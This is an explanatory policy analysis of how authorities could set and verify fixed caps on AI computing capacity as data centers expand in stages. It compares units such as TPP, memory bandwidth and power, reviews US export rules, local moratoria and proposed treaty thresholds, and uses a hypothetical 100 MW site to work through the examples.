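# Setting and verifying fixed limits on the staged expansion of AI computing capacity

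## What a limit on AI computing capacity is, and why sites grow in stages

A limit on AI computing capacity is a rule about how much computing power a company, a site or a country may hold for making and running AI models. It applies to the hardware rather than the models themselves. Governments already regulate AI hardware, mostly through export law, but most of their rules don't set a fixed limit. Large data centers are built in stages and their owners replace the chips inside them, so a limit also has to keep working as a site changes.

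### Chips, clusters and data centers

AI chips are processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to render images. Analysts often state a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a data center chip from 2022, that would supply the same capacity. A server holds several chips, often eight, and fast network links join servers into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places. The parts are usually close together because communication over distance is inefficient. A data center is the building or campus that houses this equipment, with its power supply and cooling.

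The chips are used for both training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more calculation than one answer, but models give billions of answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute. Many chips can do either job, so a limit on installed capacity affects both, whatever the owner bought the chips for.

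Computing capacity is the rate at which a cluster can calculate, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much calculation went into a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an international agreement could use either measure for its threshold. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, used both. It required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

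A cluster running at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster a tenth the size takes just under four months. Real clusters run below their rated speed, so both would take longer. A limit on capacity therefore slows a developer down, but it doesn't limit the total computation the developer can eventually do unless something also limits the time.

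### Why compute is the thing to limit

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people to combine them. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy and share it, which makes both very hard to control. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on the fact that it can't be copied this way.

Compute is detectable because training at the frontier takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centers larger than 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Compute is also excludable, since a supplier can refuse to ship a chip, whereas nobody can withdraw a published method. It is quantifiable because chips have rated speeds and an inspector can count them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief in which independent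 scientists assess how outsiders could check claims about advanced AI, lists the same properties and, like Sastry and colleagues, adds concentration. A single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so controlling supply requires the cooperation of few firms.

Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures the companies reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking that a reported amount of training compute was accurate. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Ansari's complaint concerns total FLOP, which a verifier would have to reconstruct from months of operation. Capacity is much easier to check, since the verifier can count the chips in a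 hall and multiply by their rated speed, provided they know the hall exists and can get into it. That is a fair argument for limiting capacity even where the main worry is about training.

Compute is not a good measure of how dangerous a model is. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute. A limit on capacity restricts industrial-scale AI development but leaves most smaller projects unaffected.

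### Caps, licence triggers and reporting thresholds

Rules that specify a number of chips or operations can look similar but work quite differently. A cap is a fixed ceiling that the operator may not exceed without a new decision. A licence trigger is a level above which the operator needs permission, but the authority can grant every request, so total capacity can keep rising. An operator that crosses a reporting threshold must report to the authority but is free to proceed.

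Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds. The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to Ansari, the Act presumes that such models pose systemic risk and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. None of these requirements forbids building a large model. Malaysia may soon add a reporting duty on the hardware itself. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

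The clearest licence trigger now in force is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export law. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the power of about 750 H100s. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, calls this a "license trigger" and stresses that the rule does not ban US chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and a supplier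 with a licence may exceed 12 million TPP.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, came closer to a cap. It limited most countries to 790 million TPP of advanced US chips through 2027, nearly 50,000 H100s by the estimate in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. The exemptions were large. Eighteen allied destinations had no cap, orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could qualify for an authorisation that put their chips outside the country totals. Those companies would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Because that limit was a percentage, the number of chips allowed elsewhere would have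 grown with the company's total.

One part of the rule did set a numerical limit for individual companies. A firm from outside the restricted countries could get authorisation to build data centers in specified locations "up to a specified scale" (Mondaq), which Khaleej Times puts at roughly 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. The limit never had any practical effect because BIS did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including the data center authorisations (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

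A search found no government that now imposes a hard cap on one developer's total compute. This is weak evidence that no such cap exists, since a single search can miss a rule and a licence condition that sets a cap could be unpublished. The closest numerical cap the search found is in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of that chip's US volume but does not limit a developer's total compute.

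### Who can set a limit

Export licensing is the most developed of the available powers. It used to apply mainly when chips were shipped, but the November rule extends it to how they are used after installation. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data center can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to serve restricted customers above the threshold. The rule also counts the combined capacity of data centers connected so that they can work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting an order between two buildings that share their work. The rule's purpose is still narrow. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. It governs who uses American chips abroad and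 gives BIS no power over how many an American company installs at home.

A domestic site needs permits and a grid connection. State and local authorities decide what an owner may build and where, and the utility or grid operator decides how much electricity the site may draw. In August 2026, Texas moved to slow data center construction and to make developers disclose more before they build (Combs, 2026, *Texas to slow down data centre construction amid AI boom*). These bodies can stop a project outright, but they ordinarily regulate buildings and electricity use and have had little reason to ask which chips go inside. Pressure from Washington currently favors more domestic construction. In November 2026, President Trump warned that slowing it would cost the country its lead in AI, and he threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build abroad (Gulf News, *Trump threatens 'tremendous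 tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*).

An international agreement could in principle cover every large site, but none exists yet. Ansari describes the proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals with concrete enforcement or verification measures. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and only two would cap chip production. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check that notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics.

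### Why sites grow in stages

A gigawatt data center comes online in stages. Power from the grid or an on-site plant becomes available in blocks as substations, transformers and generators are finished. Chips arrive in batches from a supply chain that serves every large developer and in which one company does most of the advanced manufacturing. Because so much money is involved, owners and lenders have a strong reason to see one hall running before they pay for the next.

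*AI data centers updates*, a running log of estimates for large sites by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows these steps. On 1 November 2026 it recorded an expansion from 618 to 824 MW at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas. That step added about 100,000 Nvidia B300 chips, 255,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity and $7.8 billion of capital cost, and it brought the site to the full power that Epoch AI had projected. A day earlier the log recorded a fivefold increase in one step, from 42 to 210 MW, at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site. Later blocks may also provide more computing capacity per megawatt than earlier ones. At New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, an October expansion supplied about 1,040 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with an average of about 750 at the existing site.

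Because sites are built in blocks, an authority can require the operator to get separate permission before switching on each block of capacity. Each of these blocks is a stage. Staging lets the authority review a project several times instead of once. It also means that the authority gives the first approval before anyone knows which chips the last hall will hold.

A permit that fixes only a site's halls and electricity still lets its computing capacity grow, because the owner can install more efficient chips. Suppose an authority approves a site with two halls and 100 MW of electricity. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's site at Wuhu in China, which has an estimated 53,000 H100-equivalents on 197 MW, it would hold about 27,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner later replaced those chips with hardware as efficient as that at Lake Mariner, which has 293,000 H100-equivalents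 on 210 MW, the site would hold about 140,000, or about five times as many, and would still comply with the permit. Most owners would probably gain less from a single replacement, because Wuhu runs on Huawei chips and on an Nvidia model made for the restricted Chinese market.

Wuhu also shows that outside observers can learn little about a site's compute from its power alone. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI revised its view of which chips the site contains. Its power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but its compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

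## Choosing the unit in which the limit is written

The unit of a cap determines which changes at a site count as growth. The candidate units are electric power, the number of chips, two measures of chip speed, memory, network speed and the total computation used in a training run.

We can compare the units using the hypothetical two-hall site from the previous section. From here on, its 100 MW is IT power, the electricity available to computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. Suppose the owner fills the site with H100s. Each draws up to 700 W, or about 1.4 kW with its share of the server and network, so the site could power about 71,000. The 1.4 kW is a working assumption, and other estimates differ. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, which would put about 100,000 chips on the same site.

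### Megawatts and chip counts

Power is the easiest unit for an outsider to measure. The utility already meters the site, and infrared imaging can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center. Ansari's study of hardware mechanisms rates power monitoring as usable today for coarse detection, but warns that power alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. This matters less for a cap on capacity, which applies whatever the chips are doing.

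A utility's meter measures power for the whole site, though, while the cap would apply only to IT power. If cooling and losses add 20 percent to the IT load, the example site draws 120 MW from the grid. If the owner improves the cooling so that this overhead falls to 10 percent, the site can run 109 MW of computing equipment on the same 120 MW. The extra 9 MW could power about 6,500 more H100s without changing the utility's reading, so the authority needs its own meter on the supply to the computing halls. Even a perfect reading there would not show a switch to more efficient chips.

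An inspector can count chips by walking through a data center. Cloud providers' billing records also show the types of chip allocated and the hours each customer used them. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own business and leave out hardware that companies run for themselves. An authority also has to decide what counts as a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors for later research.

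A limit on the number of chips would count an H100 the same as a successor several times faster. The authority could write the limit as "71,000 H100s or their equivalent", but it would then need a rule for converting other chips into H100s, and that rule would have to use some measure of speed.

### Chip speed: TPP and FLOP/s

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as

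TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the basic step in running a neural network. Manufacturers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.

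Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the product is the same. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the Diffusion Rule's country quota with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also works out to 15,800 TPP per GPU.

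The technical notes to the 2023 rule remove most of the ambiguity in calculating a chip's TPP. The peak rate is the highest the manufacturer claims in its literature. If TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. Values must be for dense matrices, so the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises for matrices in which the chip can skip some of the zeros do not count. The TPP of a chip with several processing units is the sum over all of them, so a maker gains nothing by putting two processors in one package.

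FLOP/s at a stated precision is a simpler unit because it leaves out the multiplication by bit length, but the limit has to state the precision. Executive Order 14110 did not specify a precision for its cluster threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The 71,000 H100s at the example site can perform 7.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second at 16 bits, which is under the threshold, and 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> at 8 bits, which is over it. Their aggregate TPP is about 1.12 billion at either precision.

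A limit that names one precision leaves a different gap, because it doesn't count extra speed at other precisions. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 6,000 trillion at 4 bits would have a TPP of 24,000, based on the 4-bit figure. Under a cap on 16-bit FLOP/s, it would count the same as an older chip with the same 16-bit speed, even if its owner does most of the work at 4 bits. TPP is therefore the better of the two units, although multiplying by bit length is only a convention and doesn't measure how useful a 4-bit operation is.

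Anyone who knows a chip's model can calculate its TPP from the data sheet. An independent laboratory can also measure it. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires a third-party laboratory to confirm a chip's TPP, memory and interconnect figures before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. A site authority could use the same procedure for a chip whose maker publishes no reliable data sheet.

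A site cap shouldn't copy the export list's definition of which chips count. The 2023 list starts at a TPP of 1,600, and it leaves out chips below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,580 each would together have about the same TPP as one H100, yet none of them would be on the list. That cut-off saves a lot of paperwork for a supplier checking single shipments. It would create a loophole in a site cap, although using it would be expensive because slow chips need more power and space for the same work.

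TPP also does not measure how quickly a chip can access its data. Nvidia's H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so the figure of about 750 chips that The Vanguard USA gives for the November 2026 threshold applies to either model.

### Memory and network bandwidth

An AI chip keeps the model it is working on in memory chips (DRAM) mounted beside the processor. Memory capacity is how much data fits there, and memory bandwidth is how much data can move between memory and processor each second. An H100 has 80 GB of capacity and 3,350 GB/s of bandwidth, and an H200 has 141 GB and 4,800 GB/s. These figures are on the same data sheets as total processing performance (TPP), so anyone who can look up TPP can look them up too. Neither figure changes when a chipmaker speeds up only the processor's arithmetic.

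US rules already use memory as a separate test. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip bound for China can get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains total DRAM bandwidth as the aggregate memory bandwidth between the processor and its DRAM.

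Network bandwidth is the rate at which chips or servers can exchange data. Executive Order 14110 applied its cluster threshold only to machines networked at above 100 Gbit/s, so a large number of poorly connected machines didn't qualify as a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements, of which five restrict bandwidth or latency and only two restrict a chip's operation rate or precision. An inspector can read bandwidth from the ratings of the switches and adapters, and cloud providers log how much of it customers use.

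A network limit makes it harder to use many chips for one training run. It doesn't cover adding more chips at the same link speed or replacing them with faster ones. It also does little to limit inference, because most requests need only one server or a few, and a thousand servers can answer different users without exchanging data. Ansari lists distributed training methods, which spread a run across separate locations, among the threats to compute governance. As those methods improve, a network limit will also restrict training less.

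### Total FLOP in a training run

The units so far describe equipment. Total FLOP describes work done, and the usual estimate for a training run is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data, for one another or for repairs. For 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent for 100 days, the formula gives 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

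The developer knows all four terms. A cloud provider knows the first two and can get the hours from its billing records. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Chip-hours give an upper bound on the compute used. The run above takes 24 million chip-hours, which at full speed would be 8.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To find the true figure, the provider also needs the utilisation, which requires readings from inside the machines.

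Total FLOP is the only candidate that increases when a training job runs longer on the same equipment, but it doesn't measure how much equipment there is. An owner could double the number of chips, run each training job for half as long and report the same figure for each job.

With one H100 adapter of 400 Gbit/s per chip, a common arrangement, the example site has the following size in each unit.

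| Unit | Calculation | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | given | 100 MW |
| Chips | 100 MW ÷ 1.4 kW | about 71,000 H100s |
| Aggregate TPP | 71,000 × 15,800 | about 1.12 billion |
| FLOP/s at 16 bits | 71,000 × 989 trillion | 7.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Memory capacity | 71,000 × 80 GB | about 5.7 million GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 71,000 × 3.35 TB/s | about 238,000 TB/s |
| Network bandwidth | 71,000 × 400 Gbit/s | about 28,000 Tbit/s |
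| Total FLOP of a 100-day run | FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million s | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

### Why training and inference need different limits

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every new token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. Take a model with 30 billion parameters, all of which it uses for each token, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) apiece. It takes up 60 GB and fits on one H100. Reading 60 GB at 3,350 GB/s takes about 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 60 billion operations, which the H100 can do in 0.06 milliseconds. So the processor spends nearly all its time waiting, and the speed limit for one conversation is roughly

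tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

That gives about 56 tokens per second on an H100 and 80 on an H200, although the two chips have the same TPP.

Operators get more out of the processor by serving many conversations at once, because reading the parameters once can then produce a token for each. In this example, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 300 simultaneous conversations. Each conversation also needs memory for its own working data. After loading the model, the H100 has 20 GB left for this and the H200 has 81 GB, so the H200's advantage in serving users can exceed its 43 percent advantage in bandwidth. Bandwidth matters less for processing a long prompt, which depends mainly on arithmetic because the chip can process all the tokens together.

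Training is like the long prompt on a much larger scale. The chips process huge batches of text whose tokens the developer already has, so they can use the parameters on thousands of tokens each time they read them, which keeps the processors busy. Training needs a fast network because the chips must combine their results after every step to continue from the same updated model. TPP is a good guide to how fast a site can train, provided the network keeps up, but a much poorer guide to how much text the site can generate.

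The EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice all set duties by the compute used in training, and none attaches a duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI at the inference stage. Their thresholds therefore miss the better results that developers can get from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Ansari credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying this as one of four ways to stay under a training threshold, along with fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training.

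Ansari's illustration is a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> with extra inference. Ansari presents this as a possibility and reports no measurement of a hundredfold exchange, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it were that large, the example site could train the smaller model in about ten hours and run it for the rest of the year, and a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would never apply.

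The paper concludes that training thresholds are still useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens after training. This is less of a problem for a cap on installed capacity, because a chip counts towards the cap whatever it is used for. The trigger in the November 2026 US rule is similar, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to hinder the training of advanced models. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so someone still has to know what the chips are doing. And because the unit is TPP, a customer who moved from H100s to H200s would gain inference capacity without coming any closer to the threshold.

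### Testing a pair of units

For a site that can do both jobs, aggregate TPP and aggregate memory bandwidth are the best pair of quantities to limit. The example site's cap would be 1.12 billion TPP and 238,000 TB/s, and the owner could not exceed either figure without a new decision. The January 2026 rule is a precedent for testing both quantities, but it applies them to single chips, and adding up memory bandwidth over a whole site is a proposal.

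Replacing all 71,000 H100s with H200s would raise memory bandwidth to about 341,000 TB/s, which would break the cap's bandwidth limit even though IT power, chip count, TPP and FLOP/s would stay the same. Switching to a new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would double the site's TPP without changing its memory bandwidth, and so would break the cap's TPP limit.

Some changes can increase what a site can do without exceeding either limit. A maker could fit larger memory without making it faster, which would let the site serve more conversations at once. The laboratories in the January rule already confirm memory capacity, so an authority could record that figure too and add a third limit if capacity and bandwidth began to diverge. An owner could also connect the site to another one and train a single model across both without changing either site's total. Defining what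 counts as one site would address this. According to Katten, the test in the November rule is whether digitally linked data centers share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

Like any limit on capacity, the pair does not limit running time, so training for 200 days instead of 100 would put 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into a model. An authority mainly worried about one very large model would need a separate condition on total FLOP and a way to measure it. Software improvements are even harder to account for, because no hardware unit measures them. For example, storing the 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip reads for each token and roughly doubles the rate of output.

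TPP could reasonably be paired with IT power instead. The recommended measures, TPP and memory bandwidth, both come from the owner's list of chips, so leaving chips off the list understates both. A power meter doesn't depend on the list, and about 7,100 undeclared H100s running at full load would add 10 MW to its reading. But the H200 draws no more power than the H100, so the move to H200s wouldn't count against a cap on TPP and power. It seems better to keep the cap in TPP and memory bandwidth and use the meter to check the declared list. If the authority cares only about training, it could replace memory bandwidth with network bandwidth, much as Executive Order 14110 paired operations per second with networking.

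A double cap can prevent an operator from using its full TPP allowance. At 4.8 TB/s each, the example site could install only about 50,000 H200s before it reached its memory limit, leaving about 30 percent of its TPP allowance unused. An authority that found this too strict could set the memory limit somewhat above the site's initial figure, but this would allow some growth in inference.

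## Setting the level of the limit and deciding whether it may rise

The cap on the example site, 1.12 billion TPP and 238,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, equals the capacity the owner first installed. The authority can set this level easily because it does not have to decide how much compute is dangerous, but the level is harder to defend to an owner who asks for 20 percent more. Governments and researchers chose other levels for particular aims, such as holding back a rival country or keeping training runs below a scale they consider dangerous, and their numbers make sense only in light of those aims.

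### Levels in force in the United States

The US rule on remote access, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026, sets its licence threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, for customers from restricted countries. Those customers include companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country.

The newsletter ChinaTalk calls this a very small cluster's worth of compute. It estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad in clusters large enough for frontier training. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A trigger ten times as high would still have covered sites of that size. The low trigger matters more for inference, which needs smaller clusters, and for tenants who might otherwise spread their work over many small data centers.

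A supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable. Data centers that already served restricted customers above the trigger have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) quotes the rule as saying that those that don't will "face future export restrictions". ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for BIS's case-by-case decisions, so an operator that must apply can't tell how much capacity BIS would allow. The trigger could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on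 the level and on how linked sites add up.

An operator that stays below 12 million TPP may still need a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" in China already covered renting them out. Katten reports that an existing control applies when a restricted company buys the capacity or is its main remote user, with more than 50 percent. A small data center with one large Chinese customer might therefore need a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable.

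The January 2026 rule on chips for China limits exports by a ratio instead of a fixed number. According to the Federal Register, the exporter must show that the total TPP of a product exported to China or Macau is at most 50 percent of the TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The count runs from the first commercial US shipment to the date of the application. If US customers had received a million H200s, exports could reach 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP. If US shipments then doubled, the ceiling would double too, without a new decision by BIS.

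The ratio fits the rule's stated aim of keeping the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It would be little use to an authority worried about total compute, because both quantities in it can grow without limit. It is also legally only a condition for case-by-case review, so BIS may still refuse an exporter who meets it.

How an authority handles applications can matter more than the level at which it requires them. The licence requirement had the effect of a ban for ByteDance and Alibaba, which applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without action, according to a disclosure from the US House of Representatives that ChinaTalk describes.

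### The Diffusion Rule and local moratoria

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its allocations to countries and companies, has no legal force. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of its control on advanced computing products made abroad with US technology.

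ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among chip and export experts when the rule came out, gives some of the reasoning behind the allocations. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research organisation RAND, said that BIS could not find diverted chips without knowing where all the data centers were, and that only such a scheme would show where chips were going. On his account, the allocations were partly a way to track chips and were not based on any finding about how much compute a country could safely hold.

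Local moratoria on data centers set their thresholds in megawatts. New York's threshold is 50 MW. Maine's bill would have used 20 MW, but the governor vetoed it. At 1.4 kW per chip, 50 MW of IT power would run about 36,000 H100s and 20 MW about 14,000. With hardware as efficient as that at Lake Mariner, 50 MW would run about 70,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much compute as the whole example site. A power threshold makes sense for protecting a grid, but it allows more compute with every generation of chips.

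### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Proposals for international agreements base their limits on the danger of the models themselves. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. States in a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in declared and monitored facilities.

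The ban starts slightly below the training compute of frontier models in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at that time, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, so the level should leave a margin for better algorithms. They add a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and many were public. States could prevent large modifications to those models, though not their use.

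Monitoring starts at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. The figure of 16 H100s follows from this threshold and the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At 8 bits and 50 percent utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, so they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years. An unmonitored owner could therefore cross the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, and smaller clusters would be harder to find.

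The reasoning is careful, but Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses that need further study, and the cluster limit is only as good as the training thresholds it is based on. A site cap alone can also do little to keep training below those thresholds. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, the example site would pass the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP threshold in about six minutes and the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP threshold in about ten hours.

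Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also aims to prevent superintelligence, along with artificial general intelligence, but its limits are much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list them as a ban above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of training or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s of processing speed, with licences required from 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The speed limit also restricts how much hardware may run the finished model, which the training limit does not. A cluster at the maximum speed would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training limit. The example site would need a licence, and at 40 percent utilisation it would take more than 13 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

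| Limit | Legal status | Size of the example site relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: 12 million TPP for restricted customers | in force | about 94 times, if all its customers were restricted |
| Diffusion Rule: 790 million TPP per country | never enforced, rescinded | 1.4 times |
| New York: 50 MW | moratorium | 2 times |
| Maine: 20 MW | vetoed | 5 times |
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | proposal | about 4,400 times |
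| Aguirre: 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | proposal | 0.7 times at 16 bits |

The example site would have exceeded a whole country's allocation under the Diffusion Rule, yet Aguirre's ban would leave it legal.

### What a constant cap permits as algorithms improve

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the yearly factor is g, then

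compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g<sup>t</sup>

After two years, the same ability would take 1/9 of today's compute at the lower rate and 1/3,600 at the higher. A run that takes the example site 100 days today would then take 11 days at the lower rate and 40 minutes at the higher. If the developer still used the full 100 days, its 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would achieve as much as between 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 8.7 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would with today's methods. No known training run has come close to the upper figure, so nobody can say what abilities such a run would bring.

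The calculation assumes that new methods work equally well at every scale and that researchers will keep finding them at the same rate. A cap might slow that rate, because researchers test their ideas on the chips it limits. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At the threefold rate they use as the historical trend, a gain of that size would take nearly two years.

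Even at the lower rate, algorithmic progress would undermine a constant cap within a few years. The bans proposed by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000. Algorithmic progress would make up that difference in a little over six years at the lower rate and in about 20 months at the higher.

### Fixed, rising and falling ceilings

An authority can hold the ceiling constant, raise it on a schedule or lower it. The table shows the effect of each policy on the example site over two years. The last two columns give the permitted compute as a multiple of what today's ceiling allows with today's algorithms.

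| Ceiling | TPP after two years | If compute needs fall 3 times a year | If they fall 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.12 billion | 9 | 3,600 |
| Rises 50 percent a year | 2.53 billion | 20 | 8,100 |
| Falls to a third each year | 125 million | 1 | 400 |

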